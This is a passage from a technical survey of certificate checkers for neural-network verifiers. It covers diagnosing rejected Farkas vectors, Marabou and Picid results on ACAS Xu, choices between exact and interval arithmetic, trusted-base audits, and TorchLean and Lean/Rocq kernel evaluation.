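| False claim | the leaf contains a point that the network confirms as a counterexample | report SAT |
| Resources exhausted | the checker stops without a verdict | shorten or divide the certificate |

### Finding the cause

The first test should look for reading errors, because they make the other tests meaningless. The checker can evaluate the network exactly on a few inputs and compare the results with ONNX Runtime's. For a normally trained network, the two should agree to several digits. A large difference suggests swapped inputs, a transposed weight matrix or a missing constant. If the checker swapped the two inputs of the toy network, the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) would give 2·x1 − 2·x2 − b2, and the total would change from −2 to 8. If the checker converts a decimal differently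 from the verifier, the effect is much smaller. Moving the lower bound of x1 by 10⁻⁹ changes the total by only 2 × 10⁻⁹, which matters only at leaves with almost no margin. Reading errors can also cause false accepts, so this test is worth running even when every leaf passes.

The next step is to look at the lower end of the total's interval, which the sign test does not need. If the lower end is 0 or more, the vector cannot prove the leaf empty in any arithmetic. If the lower end is negative and the interval contains 0, the vector may or may not be valid. For example, suppose a binary64 checker adds 2^53, 1, −2^53 and −1.5 in that order. It gets the interval [−1.5, 0.5] and rejects the vector, but the exact total is −0.5, so the vector is valid. This diagnosis can run outside the checker because it never causes an acceptance.

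If the exact total is 0 or more, the next step is to solve the leaf's linear constraints again. If they have no solution, the claim about the leaf was true and only the vector was bad. If they have a solution, it may or may not be a counterexample. Suppose the verifier had split only on the first neuron of the toy network and tried to close the case where that neuron is active. The linear constraints there allow x1 = 2, x2 = 0, b1 = f1 = 2, b2 = −4 and f2 = y = 0.25. The real network returns 0 for the input (2, 0), because ReLU(−4) is 0, so this solution is not a counterexample. The claim about the network is true, but the certificate is incomplete because the verifier should have split on the second neuron too.

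If the network produces a forbidden output at that point, the claim is false. Exact arithmetic can confirm this for a ReLU network, but only for the network as defined over the real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues mention counterexamples on some VNN-COMP benchmarks that may not exist in a floating-point implementation of the same network.

Running out of time or memory is no evidence for or against the claim. Leaves can be checked independently, so the checker can save the leaves it has accepted and resume later. Several machines can also divide the leaves among themselves, as long as one of them confirms that no leaf is missing. The checker should also limit how many bits a number can have. A multiplier of 2^-1000000000 takes a few bytes in a file, but adding 1 to it in exact arithmetic produces an integer of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. This limit can cause false rejects but no false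 accepts.

### The 77 failed leaves

In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested a verifier and its proof checker on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. The checker rejected only 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the 113 UNSAT proofs. These failures occurred in 16 proofs, most of which had very few, but one had a significant number. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query is numerically difficult, for example because some coefficients are very small.

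They then passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses sound arithmetic. It proved each leaf empty in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts for those leaves were right even though the vectors were wrong. Solving all 77 took at most about 26 minutes. However, cvc5 is far too slow to replace Marabou. In later preliminary tests, it solved no complete ACAS Xu query within two hours.

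Marabou can reach a correct verdict but produce a bad proof because of how it records its vectors. For every variable, it stores one vector for the current lower bound and one for the upper bound. Whenever it tightens a bound using an equation, it multiplies the vectors of the other variables by their coefficients, adds them up and adds the vector for the equation. It does this in floating point, so rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps until the vector no longer reproduces the bound, even though the bound may still be correct.

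The acceptances are weaker evidence than the 77 repairs. The checker was written in C++ and computed in floating point, so an acceptance means only that the computed total was negative. The error bound for hardware arithmetic guarantees that the exact total is negative only if the computed total is below zero by more than about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. If that sum is a million, a computed total of −10⁻³ is safe but −10⁻⁹ is not. Isac and colleagues do not report the margins, so the published results don't show how many leaves were close to zero. Their description of the test requires a negative total and does not mention a tolerance, so an auditor would have to look for one in the source code of the version that ran.

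The accepted proofs also do not cover the simplification of each query, because Marabou did this before it began to record a proof. Isac and colleagues turned off the other bound-tightening steps that could not yet produce proofs. The results are therefore good evidence that Marabou's search was right on these queries, but they do not prove that the original properties hold.

Isac and colleagues reran the same 180 queries in 2025 to test proof minimisation, and one query still either failed its proof check or ran out of memory. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a new verifier, built on Marabou, that handles failures differently. It tests each vector before writing it to the proof. If the vector fails, the verifier writes a "hole", a step marked as unproved, so that an external solver can try to fill it. If the vector passes, the verifier converts it to the required format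 in exact arithmetic with GMP. Carcara, a separate checker that is not formally verified, then checks the whole proof in arbitrary precision.

The results, without parallel solving, were:

| Benchmark | Valid proofs | Proofs with holes | Invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| CERSYVE (controllers) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| SAFENLP (text classifiers) | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST_FC (digit classifiers) | 204 | 0 | 0 |

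The table gives 99.2% valid proofs, although the paper reports more than 99.9%. With parallel solving, the share is also 99.2%, and two proofs are invalid, both in CERSYVE. The invalid proofs matter most for judging the older checker. Carcara rejected them even though Picid writes a vector to the proof only if it passes the first test. Isac and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability. The floating-point test probably accepted vectors that prove nothing, an error that a floating-point checker cannot rule out.

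On one CERSYVE query, Picid wrongly returned UNSAT although Marabou found a counterexample. Picid's proof contained holes, which mark the parts of the search where the mistake could be. A checker should therefore return "incomplete" for a proof with holes and never accept it.

Running out of memory is a more common obstacle than bad vectors. In the minimisation experiment, the original Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing unused lemmas during the search eliminated these failures, but 29 queries then reached the five-hour limit.

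### Comparing the repairs

Once the cause is known, the choice of repair depends on what it adds to the trusted base:

| Repair | Fixes a margin lost to rounding | Fixes a flawed vector | Adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the precision | usually | no | nothing, if one program handles every precision |
| Recompute the total exactly | yes | no | the exact arithmetic |
| Re-solve the leaf and check the new vector | usually | yes | nothing |
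| Re-solve the leaf and accept the solver's verdict | yes | yes | the whole solver |

Raising the precision is the easiest fix, and in the integer checker it only means choosing a larger p. It does not help if the vector is bad, because the total is then 0 or more at any precision. It also does not help if the interval is wide because of the dependency problem.

Exact recomputation settles whether the vector works, however small the margin. For the 77 failed leaves, it might have shown that some vectors do work, if rounding in the C++ checker had caused the rejection. The experiment did not test this. Desmartin and colleagues later planned to look for proofs that the C++ checker rejects and their exact checker accepts. In the later tests of the Imandra checker, both programs accepted every proof, so those tests found no such cases.

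Re-solving is the only one of the three responses that can replace a bad vector. The solver doesn't have to be trusted if it returns a new vector, or a small tree with further splits, that the checker tests in the usual way. Isac and colleagues make a similar suggestion for proof-producing solvers, whose proof of the leaf could replace the faulty part of the tree. In the experiment, cvc5 confirmed the leaves, but relying on its answers means trusting a large program. Its answers also depend on the bounds it received. If some of these came from lemmas that Marabou derived earlier in the tree, a wrong lemma can make a nonempty leaf look empty.

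### Intervals first, exact fractions for the rest

A checker can combine two arithmetics by testing every leaf with intervals and recomputing only the rejected ones exactly. If an interval check takes time t_I, an exact check takes t_Q, and intervals reject a share p of the leaves, the average time per leaf is

t_I + p·t_Q.

For the Marabou experiment, p is 77 / 1.46 million, or about 0.005%. On one set of queries, the Imandra checker took 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. If an exact check takes 8,000 times as long as an interval check, the average time per check is 1 + 0.000053 × 8,000 ≈ 1.4 times the interval time.

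This is only an illustration, because the failure rate comes from ACAS Xu and the ratio of 8,000 comes from a different benchmark, a network for vehicles on curved paths. The faster program in that comparison used plain floating point, not intervals. An interval checker that adds in the same order rejects every leaf that a floating-point checker rejects, and probably a few more, so its p would be at least as high.

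The result depends strongly on p and on the speed of the exact check. The last column uses the earlier rough estimate that exact arithmetic on short numbers takes 100 times as long as floating point:

| Share of leaves that intervals reject | Exact check 8,000 times slower | Exact check 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (Marabou, 2022) | 1.4 | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 6.24% (integer programming) | 500 | 7.2 |

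Floating-point checks left 6.24% of leaves open in Hoen and Gleixner's easy problems. Delays are spread unevenly across queries, which an average doesn't show. Most of the 113 Marabou queries would have needed no exact checks, while the one with many failures would have taken much longer. If the exact check also rejects a leaf, re-solving it adds more time.

A checker that accepts a leaf when either interval or exact arithmetic accepts it can give a false accept if either one is wrong, so users have to trust both, whatever the value of p. In the illustration, 99.995% of the leaves are checked with intervals alone. The exact code does not protect those leaves, but an error in it could still cause a false accept at one of the others. An auditor also has to read both arithmetics. In a proof assistant, the theorem for the combined checker follows in one line from the theorems for the two parts,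 but somebody has to prove both of those. A fixed-point checker avoids most of this because it can repeat a failed leaf with a larger p, and the same theorem covers both attempts.

If the checker accepts a leaf only when both exact and interval arithmetic accept it, a false accept requires an error in both programs at that leaf or in the code they share. Such a checker takes at least as long as an exact one. A faster option is to recheck a random sample of the accepted leaves exactly. An interval acceptance implies that the exact total is negative, so a single disagreement means that one of the programs has a bug. If 1,000 random leaves produce no disagreement, the share of wrong acceptances is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Sampling is useful for testing, but it does not prove that the remaining leaves were accepted correctly, and a single wrong acceptance can hide a counterexample.

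### Floating point outside the checker

Fast arithmetic adds nothing to the trusted base if it only helps to prepare the certificate. Picid's first test, for example, catches bad vectors while the verifier still has the leaf in memory, and an error in the test leads to an unnecessary hole or a proof that Carcara rejects. Gokavarapu likewise allows a solver's numerical tolerances to affect the certificates it exports, but leaves acceptance to the exact checker alone. The slow check still has to run on every leaf, so preparation should make the certificate as short as possible.

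Proof minimisation uses spare margin to remove lemmas. Suppose the total at a leaf is −2, and the vector relies on a lemma that lowers the upper bound of some variable from 1 to 0. If the variable's coefficient is 1, the total without the lemma is −1, which is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary at this leaf. The algorithm tries removing the lemmas that change the total least first, and stops when the margin runs out. The verifier then deletes any lemma that no part of the proof still uses. On ACAS Xu, proof minimisation and dependency tracing together reduced the average checking time in Marabou's own checker from 66.4 to 7.8 seconds.

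Minimisation can also cause rejections, because it leaves thin margins by design. The printed algorithm removes a lemma even if the change equals the whole margin. That is fine when the vector proves a bound, but at a leaf it leaves a total of exactly 0, which fails because the checker requires a negative total. A margin of 10⁻¹⁵ is enough for an exact checker but not for an interval checker whose totals are uncertain by 10⁻¹⁰. The producer can avoid both problems by keeping a reserve larger than the checker's rounding error and restoring the deleted lemmas if a leaf still fails.

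## Counting what must be trusted

A certificate can pass every test and still prove nothing about the network on disk if, for example, the checker misread a weight. To find such weak points, an auditor follows the data from the input files to the verdict and asks at each step whether a mistake there could cause a false accept.

### An audit procedure

1. Write down the claim, including the files it refers to and whether it covers the real-number network or the deployed one.
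2. List everything the data pass through: code, libraries, settings and hardware.
3. Imagine that each part returns the most misleading result it could. If the checker could then accept a false claim, the part belongs to the trusted base. Otherwise, cross it off.
4. For each remaining part, note its size, who has reviewed or used it, and whether anyone has proved it correct. If there is a proof, note what the theorem assumes.
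5. Repeat the audit when the compiler, a library or the hardware changes.

The third step removes a lot of code from what must be trusted. If the checker misreads a multiplier in the certificate, the sign test still correctly decides whether the resulting vector proves the leaf empty, so the mistake can only cause a false reject. The same is true of mistakes in the code that shortens proofs or chooses the number of binary places.

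The code that reads the query must still be trusted. If the toy network's second weight is changed from −2 to 2 and x1 ranges over [−2, 3], the input (1.2, 1) gives an output of 0.4, which is forbidden. If the checker drops a minus sign and reads the range as [2, 3], the output is at least 2 on the whole region. A certificate for this smaller region can be correct, so the checker would accept it.

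A checker with a bug will normally accept a false certificate only if the verifier makes the same mistake, which can easily happen if the two programs share code. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's C++ checker is part of Marabou itself. The Imandra checker is a separate program, but it receives Marabou's proof as a JSON file, as Desmartin and colleagues describe. If the equations and bounds also come from Marabou, its code for reading networks must still be trusted unless another program compares them with the original files.

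The query itself can also be wrong. The VNN-LIB format can only describe violations, so the user has to negate the property by hand. Suppose class 0 must have the highest of three scores. The negation is that class 1 *or* class 2 scores at least as high as class 0. If the user writes "and" instead, the scores (1, 2, 0) no longer count as a violation, although class 1 wins. Even a correct checker would then confirm the wrong claim. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line in mathematical notation and a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. People are unlikely to read a file that long closely, so the program that generated it must also be trusted.

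### Four designs

The table applies the procedure to four checkers for ReLU networks. The first three are ordinary compiled programs without a correctness proof, while the fourth has a proved soundness theorem.

| Part | Exact numbers with a large-integer library | Hardware intervals | Integer-rounded intervals | Checker proved in a proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser for the files | unproved | unproved | unproved | unproved, unless the theorem starts from the file contents |
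| Network import (operators, layouts) | unproved | unproved | unproved | unproved, unless the theorem covers it |
| Tree walk and leaf test | short, few reviewers, unproved | short, few reviewers, unproved | short, few reviewers, unproved | proved |
| Arithmetic | large library, very many users, not proved as a whole | a small library or a few rules, few reviewers | one rounding function and an overflow test | proved, on top of the proof assistant's built-in integers |
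| Compiler | must compile integer code and the library correctly | must also respect the rounding mode and the order of operations | must compile integer code correctly | only if the check runs as compiled code |
| Runtime | memory manager | any library that can change the floating-point settings | very little | the proof assistant's own runtime |
| Threads | must combine the verdicts correctly | each must also have the right floating-point settings | must combine the verdicts correctly | same as for the other designs, if it uses threads |
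| Processor | integer instructions | integer and floating-point instructions | integer instructions | integer instructions, and floating-point ones if proofs use them |
| Proof assistant | none | none | none | kernel: many users, mostly unproved; theorem statement: an auditor must read it |

In the exact design, the leaf test computes one sum without rounding or overflow, so an auditor can read it quickly. The underlying library, GMP, is much longer and includes hand-written assembly code for many processors, and few auditors could review it. GMP's wide use is a reason to trust it, but provides less assurance about a particular build, because the compiler can introduce errors. GMP's developers warn on their website that compilers often miscompile the library, and they tell users to run its test suite after building it.

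The author can shrink this part of the trusted base. If all the inputs are dyadic rationals, a leaf test does not need the code for common divisors, long division and fast multiplication that makes up much of GMP. GMP also comes with mini-gmp, a much smaller and slower version in a single C file.

By contrast, the formulas for adding and multiplying hardware intervals fit on a page, but the same source code can give valid bounds with one compiler and invalid ones with another, as in the rounding-mode bugs described earlier. An auditor therefore has to examine the compiled program and the settings of the machine that runs it. Rounding to nearest and adding an error bound removes much but not all of this work.

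The integer design does not depend on a long library or a hidden rounding mode. However, its author must write an overflow argument, and a mistake in it could make the checker accept an invalid certificate.

Which designs look best and worst therefore depends on what an audit counts:

| What the audit counts | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for this checker, including proofs | exact numbers | proof assistant |
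| All the code that runs, including libraries | integer-rounded intervals | proof assistant |
| Behaviour that the source code does not show | exact numbers and integer-rounded intervals | hardware intervals |
| Unproved code that only this checker uses | proof assistant | the three other designs, about equally |

Saying that a checker has 500 lines is therefore informative only if one also says what the count leaves out. The last row is most closely related to the risk of ordinary programming mistakes, because GMP's many users are likely to notice a wrong product, while a swapped index in a new checker may go unnoticed for years. The third row matters more to an auditor concerned about moving the checker to a new machine.

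Every checker must trust the processor it runs on. The best-known arithmetic error in a processor is the Pentium division bug of 1994, which made some chips compute 4195835/3145727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A ReLU checker can avoid division, which removes one of the more complicated instructions from the trusted base. Running the check on two kinds of processor also gives some protection against hardware errors, but none against mistakes in the shared source code.

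### Files without an agreed meaning

The first two rows of the larger table barely change from one design to another, so exact arithmetic does not help with them. These parts are also hard to prove correct. Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB has no formally defined syntax or semantics, so programs that read it cannot be proved correct. ONNX has no formal semantics either. Its documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence and refers the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for other operators.

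Anyone who proves a parser correct must therefore first define what the files mean. This is fairly easy for fully connected ReLU networks, which need only matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. Convolutions add decisions about padding, strides and axis order. Cordeiro and colleagues report that an ONNX working group has started to define a stricter profile for safety-related systems, though they describe it as embryonic.

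Many import errors produce a network that runs normally but computes a different function. George and colleagues give the example of adding a vector of constants to the wrong axis of a table of scores. If two inputs have scores (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the constants for the two classes are 10 and 20, the correct results are (11, 22) and (13, 24). A program that adds 10 to both scores of the first input and 20 to both scores of the second gets (11, 12) and (23, 24). These results have the same shape as the correct ones, so a shape check would not detect the error.

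In TorchLean, a tensor's shape is part of its type, and the system rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. The programmer must also state how a smaller tensor is broadcast to match a larger one. These rules catch many errors, but they would miss a transposed matrix between the hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, because those matrices are 50 by 50 and transposing one doesn't change its type. Comparing outputs with ONNX Runtime on a few test inputs, as in the diagnosis of failed checks, would reveal the error.

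### Running a check inside the kernel

The soundness theorem of a verified checker states that if check(query, certificate) returns true, then the query has no solution. To conclude that a particular query has no solution, we must also establish that check returns true for it, and the trusted base depends on how we do this.

The most cautious way to evaluate the function is to have the kernel unfold its definitions. The result is an ordinary theorem that another program implementing the same logic can recheck. Lean, for example, has independent kernels that share no code with the standard one. But the kernel is built for checking proofs and is slow at long calculations.

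Rocq has two faster evaluators. One translates the function into instructions for a virtual machine, and the other compiles it with the OCaml compiler. Proofs can use either one to carry out a calculation, so a bug in either could let Rocq accept a false theorem. Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions does not show whether its proof used these evaluators, so an auditor has to search the proof scripts.

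Lean's tactic native_decide compiles the function, runs it and accepts the answer. The resulting theorem depends on an axiom that the compiled code's answer is right. Lean's command for listing axioms shows this axiom, so an auditor can at least see that the theorem relies on the compiler.

This axiom requires trusting more than the compiler. A Lean programmer can attach a faster replacement to a function, and Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. The kernel uses the original definition, while compiled code runs the replacement. If the definition of f returns 0 and its replacement returns 1, the kernel proves f = 0 and native_decide proves f = 1. This is a contradiction even though the compiler has no bug. An auditor who accepts compiled evaluation therefore has to list every replacement that the check uses, including those in Lean's standard library.

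The checker can also run as an ordinary program that prints "accepted". The proof assistant then contains a theorem about the checker but none about the network. That result is often all a user needs, and the trusted base is almost the same as for compiled evaluation. However, nobody can use the result as a step in a longer proof, such as a proof that a car with a neural controller never hits the car in front.

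| How the check runs | What it adds to the trusted base | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel unfolds the definitions | nothing beyond the kernel | a theorem that other kernels can recheck |
| Rocq's virtual machine | the virtual machine | a theorem |
| Native compilation in Rocq | the translation to OCaml, the OCaml compiler and runtime | a theorem |
| Lean's native_decide | the Lean compiler, its runtime and all replacements | a theorem with an extra axiom |
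| Separate compiled program | the compiler and runtime, and the code that starts the program | a printed verdict |

### Built-in numbers

In pure logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 1,000 is the successor operation applied 1,000 times to zero, which is impractical for a checker. Proof assistants can use binary digits instead, with theorems about addition and multiplication, but that is still slow, so some kernels have built-in arithmetic.

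Lean's kernel normally uses GMP for arithmetic on large natural numbers, so an exact checker that runs in the kernel depends on GMP even if its author has proved every line correct. If GMP returned a wrong product, the kernel could accept a false equation, which could compromise proofs outside the checker too. Rechecking the proof with an independent kernel that uses a different integer library can reduce this risk.

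Rocq has built-in 63-bit integers, and axioms describe their operations. Its Bignums library builds longer integers from these in Rocq itself, with proofs, so the auditor has to trust a handful of operations on single words instead of a large library. Each operation has several implementations, though, because the kernel's ordinary evaluator, the virtual machine and the native compiler each need one. If two implementations gave different answers for the same input, a proof could use both answers to derive a contradiction.

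Built-in floating-point numbers are riskier because, in corner cases of the standard, numbers that compare as equal can behave differently. For example, 0 and −0 compare as equal, but 1/0 is ∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞. A proof assistant that treated numbers as identical whenever they compare as equal could therefore prove ∞ = −∞. To avoid this, it has to distinguish the two zeros in its logic and use a separate function for the processor's comparison.

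NaNs cause a similar problem. George and colleagues point out that the standard does not fully specify which NaN bit pattern an operation returns. If a program inside the proof assistant could read the pattern, the assistant might prove on one processor that some bit is 0 and on another that it is 1. A proof assistant can prevent this by having a single NaN in its logic and no function that reveals the pattern.

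An auditor should check these cases against the version in use. Rocq's source repository lists critical bugs in past releases and the versions they affect. A proof that avoids built-in floating point does not depend on these details, and an integer-rounded checker can avoid it while still using fixed-length numbers.

### What TorchLean proves

TorchLean shows that the statement "Lean has checked this result" covers several separate questions. George and colleagues divide TorchLean's results into three groups. "Proved" results are Lean theorems. For "checked" results, a Lean program has recomputed or tested some data. "Boundary" results depend on an external program and an explicit assumption about it.

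For certificates based on linear bounds, the Lean checker first confirms that each layer in the certificate exists in the network, has the right shape, and depends only on earlier layers. It then recomputes each layer's bounds from the previous ones and compares them with the certificate. Finally, it tests whether the output bounds imply the property. If a certificate divides the region into parts, the checker must also confirm that the parts cover the whole region.

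The plain-interval step is the best supported. George and colleagues proved that if the inputs lie in their intervals and each layer follows the interval rule, then every value in the network lies in its interval. They also proved this for the function that computes the intervals in their demonstrations. For the tighter linear bounds, they proved only some of the rules. In their summary, they label the operators for both kinds of bounds "mixed" and certificate checking "checked", with a proved core.

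The comparison in the second test needs care. In one description, the checker rounds all numbers to a fixed grid and accepts a bound if it matches the recomputed one. Suppose the grid has steps of 2^-10, the correct upper bound is 0.5001 and the certificate claims 0.4999. Rounding to nearest turns both into 0.5, so the checker accepts the claim, although the correct bound is higher than both 0.4999 and 0.5. Upper bounds must therefore round up and lower bounds down. In another description, the checker accepts bounds that are looser than its own and rejects tighter ones. This rule is safe if the checker's own bounds are safe, and it doesn't need a grid.

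**Floating point.** Lean has built-in types for binary32 and binary64 numbers, which run on the processor. They are opaque to the kernel, which has no definition of their operations and cannot prove anything about their results without extra assumptions. Even if a compiled program finds that one such number is smaller than another, no statement about real numbers follows.

TorchLean therefore includes two other models of binary32. IEEE32Exec computes with the bits of each number inside Lean and covers infinities, NaNs, subnormal numbers and both zeros. FP32 treats each operation as exact real arithmetic followed by rounding, which is easier to reason about but leaves out infinities and NaNs. George and colleagues proved that the two agree on addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, minima and maxima, as long as all the results are finite.

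They also built interval arithmetic on IEEE32Exec and proved that each operation encloses the true result. The processor's ordinary binary32 addition doesn't guarantee this, because it rounds both endpoints to the nearest representable number.

The remaining gap is between IEEE32Exec and the processor. A theorem about the deployed network must assume that the processor's addition, multiplication and ReLU match the model, and TorchLean states this assumption instead of proving it. Flushing to zero, fused operations and reordered sums can make it false. The same applies to the code for graphics processors, which TorchLean calls through an interface that the kernel can't inspect.

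**What ran in the experiments.** George and colleagues tested their system on 30 queries for a digit classifier from VNN-COMP:

| Method | Queries proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Linear bounds in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Linear bounds in Lean, with imported slopes α | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External program on a CPU | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External program on a graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 s |

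At least seven of the 13 queries that the external programs settled therefore have no matching Lean result in this table. Results from the graphics processor count as TorchLean claims only after the Lean checker confirms them.

George and colleagues describe the Lean rows as verified, but two steps ran outside the proofs. A Python program converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files to a JSON file for Lean, so an error in that program could change the network or the property. The Lean program then computed the bounds in the processor's binary64 arithmetic, for speed. Elsewhere in the paper, they classify this arithmetic as something users must trust or validate. If it rounds to nearest, the bounds can be slightly too tight, and the theorem about interval bounds does not rule this out. The rounding errors are probably much smaller than the margins on these queries, but the Lean proofs do not establish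 this.

Running the more faithful model instead would be slow. In a different experiment, which trained a neural controller by searching for counterexamples, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, or about 80,000 times as long. The comparison does not measure certificate checking, and the PyTorch code was highly optimised, but the gap explains why George and colleagues did not use the model everywhere. Checking small networks can still be fast. For a classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layers, the Lean checker took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image and confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 test images.

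An audit of a TorchLean result would start with the Python export, the arithmetic used in the run and the list of proved rules. It can skip the graphics processor and the external verifier as long as the Lean checker recomputes everything they supply.

### Leaving the leaves to a solver

A certificate can omit the Farkas vector for each leaf and list only the activation patterns that the verifier ruled out. This makes the file much smaller, but the checker then has to solve an optimisation problem at each leaf.

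Such a list could come from a verifier like NeuralSAT. As *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes, NeuralSAT chooses the phases of ReLUs one at a time. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and records a clause that forbids that combination. The paper proposes extending this mechanism to export proofs of UNSAT results, with little expected overhead.

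The logical part of such a proof is easy to check. Suppose the verifier has found that neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be active, and that neuron 1 cannot be active while neuron 2 is inactive. Neuron 2 must be either active or inactive, so neuron 1 is inactive. This step, known as resolution, involves no numbers, so it needs neither exact fractions nor intervals. But the two findings it starts from are statements about linear constraints, and the checker still needs numerical evidence for each.

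If the checker calls a linear programming solver and accepts the answer "no solution", the solver becomes part of the trusted base. Commercial solvers are large, closed-source programs that an auditor cannot read, and they compute in floating point with tolerances. The arithmetic row in the table of designs would then contain a program much bigger than GMP that allows small errors, even if the rest of the checker used exact fractions.

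As with the repair of failed leaves, the solver stays outside the trusted base if it returns its multipliers, or a small tree with a vector at each leaf, and the checker tests them. During the check, the solver then has to produce most of the data that the short certificate left out, but the checker can discard each vector after testing it.

An audit can tell the two versions apart by asking what happens if the solver always answers "no solution". In the first version, the checker accepts every certificate that covers all the patterns, while in the second it rejects them unless the solver also happens to return valid vectors.

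### The argument for verified checkers

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a proof-producing verifier shifts the burden of trust to the checker, so the checker must meet a higher standard than the verifier and ideally be proven sound. They recommend functional programming languages, in which programs consist of functions without hidden state. These functions are close to mathematical definitions, so a theorem prover can reason about them directly. The main example they give is the Imandra checker.

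Komendantskaya adds that the program and the proof should be in the same language. Otherwise, the proof may be about a description of the checker that differs from the code. Murray's certifier for deployed networks has this gap because its theorems are in Rocq and the program that produced the published numbers is in Python. In Imandra, the proof covers the functions that run, though not yet the lemmas or the original network file.

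A functional language can also remove some tests from the checker. Desmartin and colleagues define a proof tree as a data type with only two forms, a leaf and an inner node. A file that fits neither form never becomes a tree, so neither the rest of the program nor its proof has to handle it.

The main objection is speed. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that precise real arithmetic limits performance, and the Imandra checker took more than four times as long to check a proof as Marabou took to find it. This delay matters little for a network that goes into an aircraft once, but it matters more for a developer who retrains a network every day and checks thousands of queries each time.

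The objection applies more to this checker's design than to verification. Proving a program correct does not slow it down when it runs. The slow parts are the data structures and arithmetic that the developers chose because they are easy to reason about, and in the Imandra checker the lists seem to take more time than the fractions. A developer can also prove a faster version correct by showing that it always gives the same answer as the simple one. This takes more proof work, but only once, and the faster version saves time on every certificate.

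Cordeiro and colleagues suggest implementing the same checking algorithm in several languages to explore the trade-off between precision and speed. A team could run a fast, unverified checker during development and a verified one before release. The trusted base for the final claim then contains only the verified checker, as long as nobody relies on the fast checker's results.

Their longer-term proposal is to use a dependently typed language, where a type can express a property such as "this network never advises clear of conflict in this region" and a program of that type contains the proof. Everything from training to deployment would be written in that language, and its type-checker would replace the separate certificate checker. The type-checker would then be the only component that must be trusted. Libraries such as OpenBLAS would also need proofs or verified replacements, since calling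 an unverified library would break the guarantee.

Cordeiro and colleagues do not expect this soon. Existing tools have a large head start, and checking such detailed types efficiently is still an open problem, so speed is again an objection. In the short term, they propose that each tool come with a formal specification of its behaviour and, ideally, a certificate that its output meets the specification. This would mainly help an auditor with the parts that all designs in the table share. A formal specification of ONNX and VNN-LIB would define what it means for the parser and the import code to be correct, and a theorem could then start from the files that the user has.
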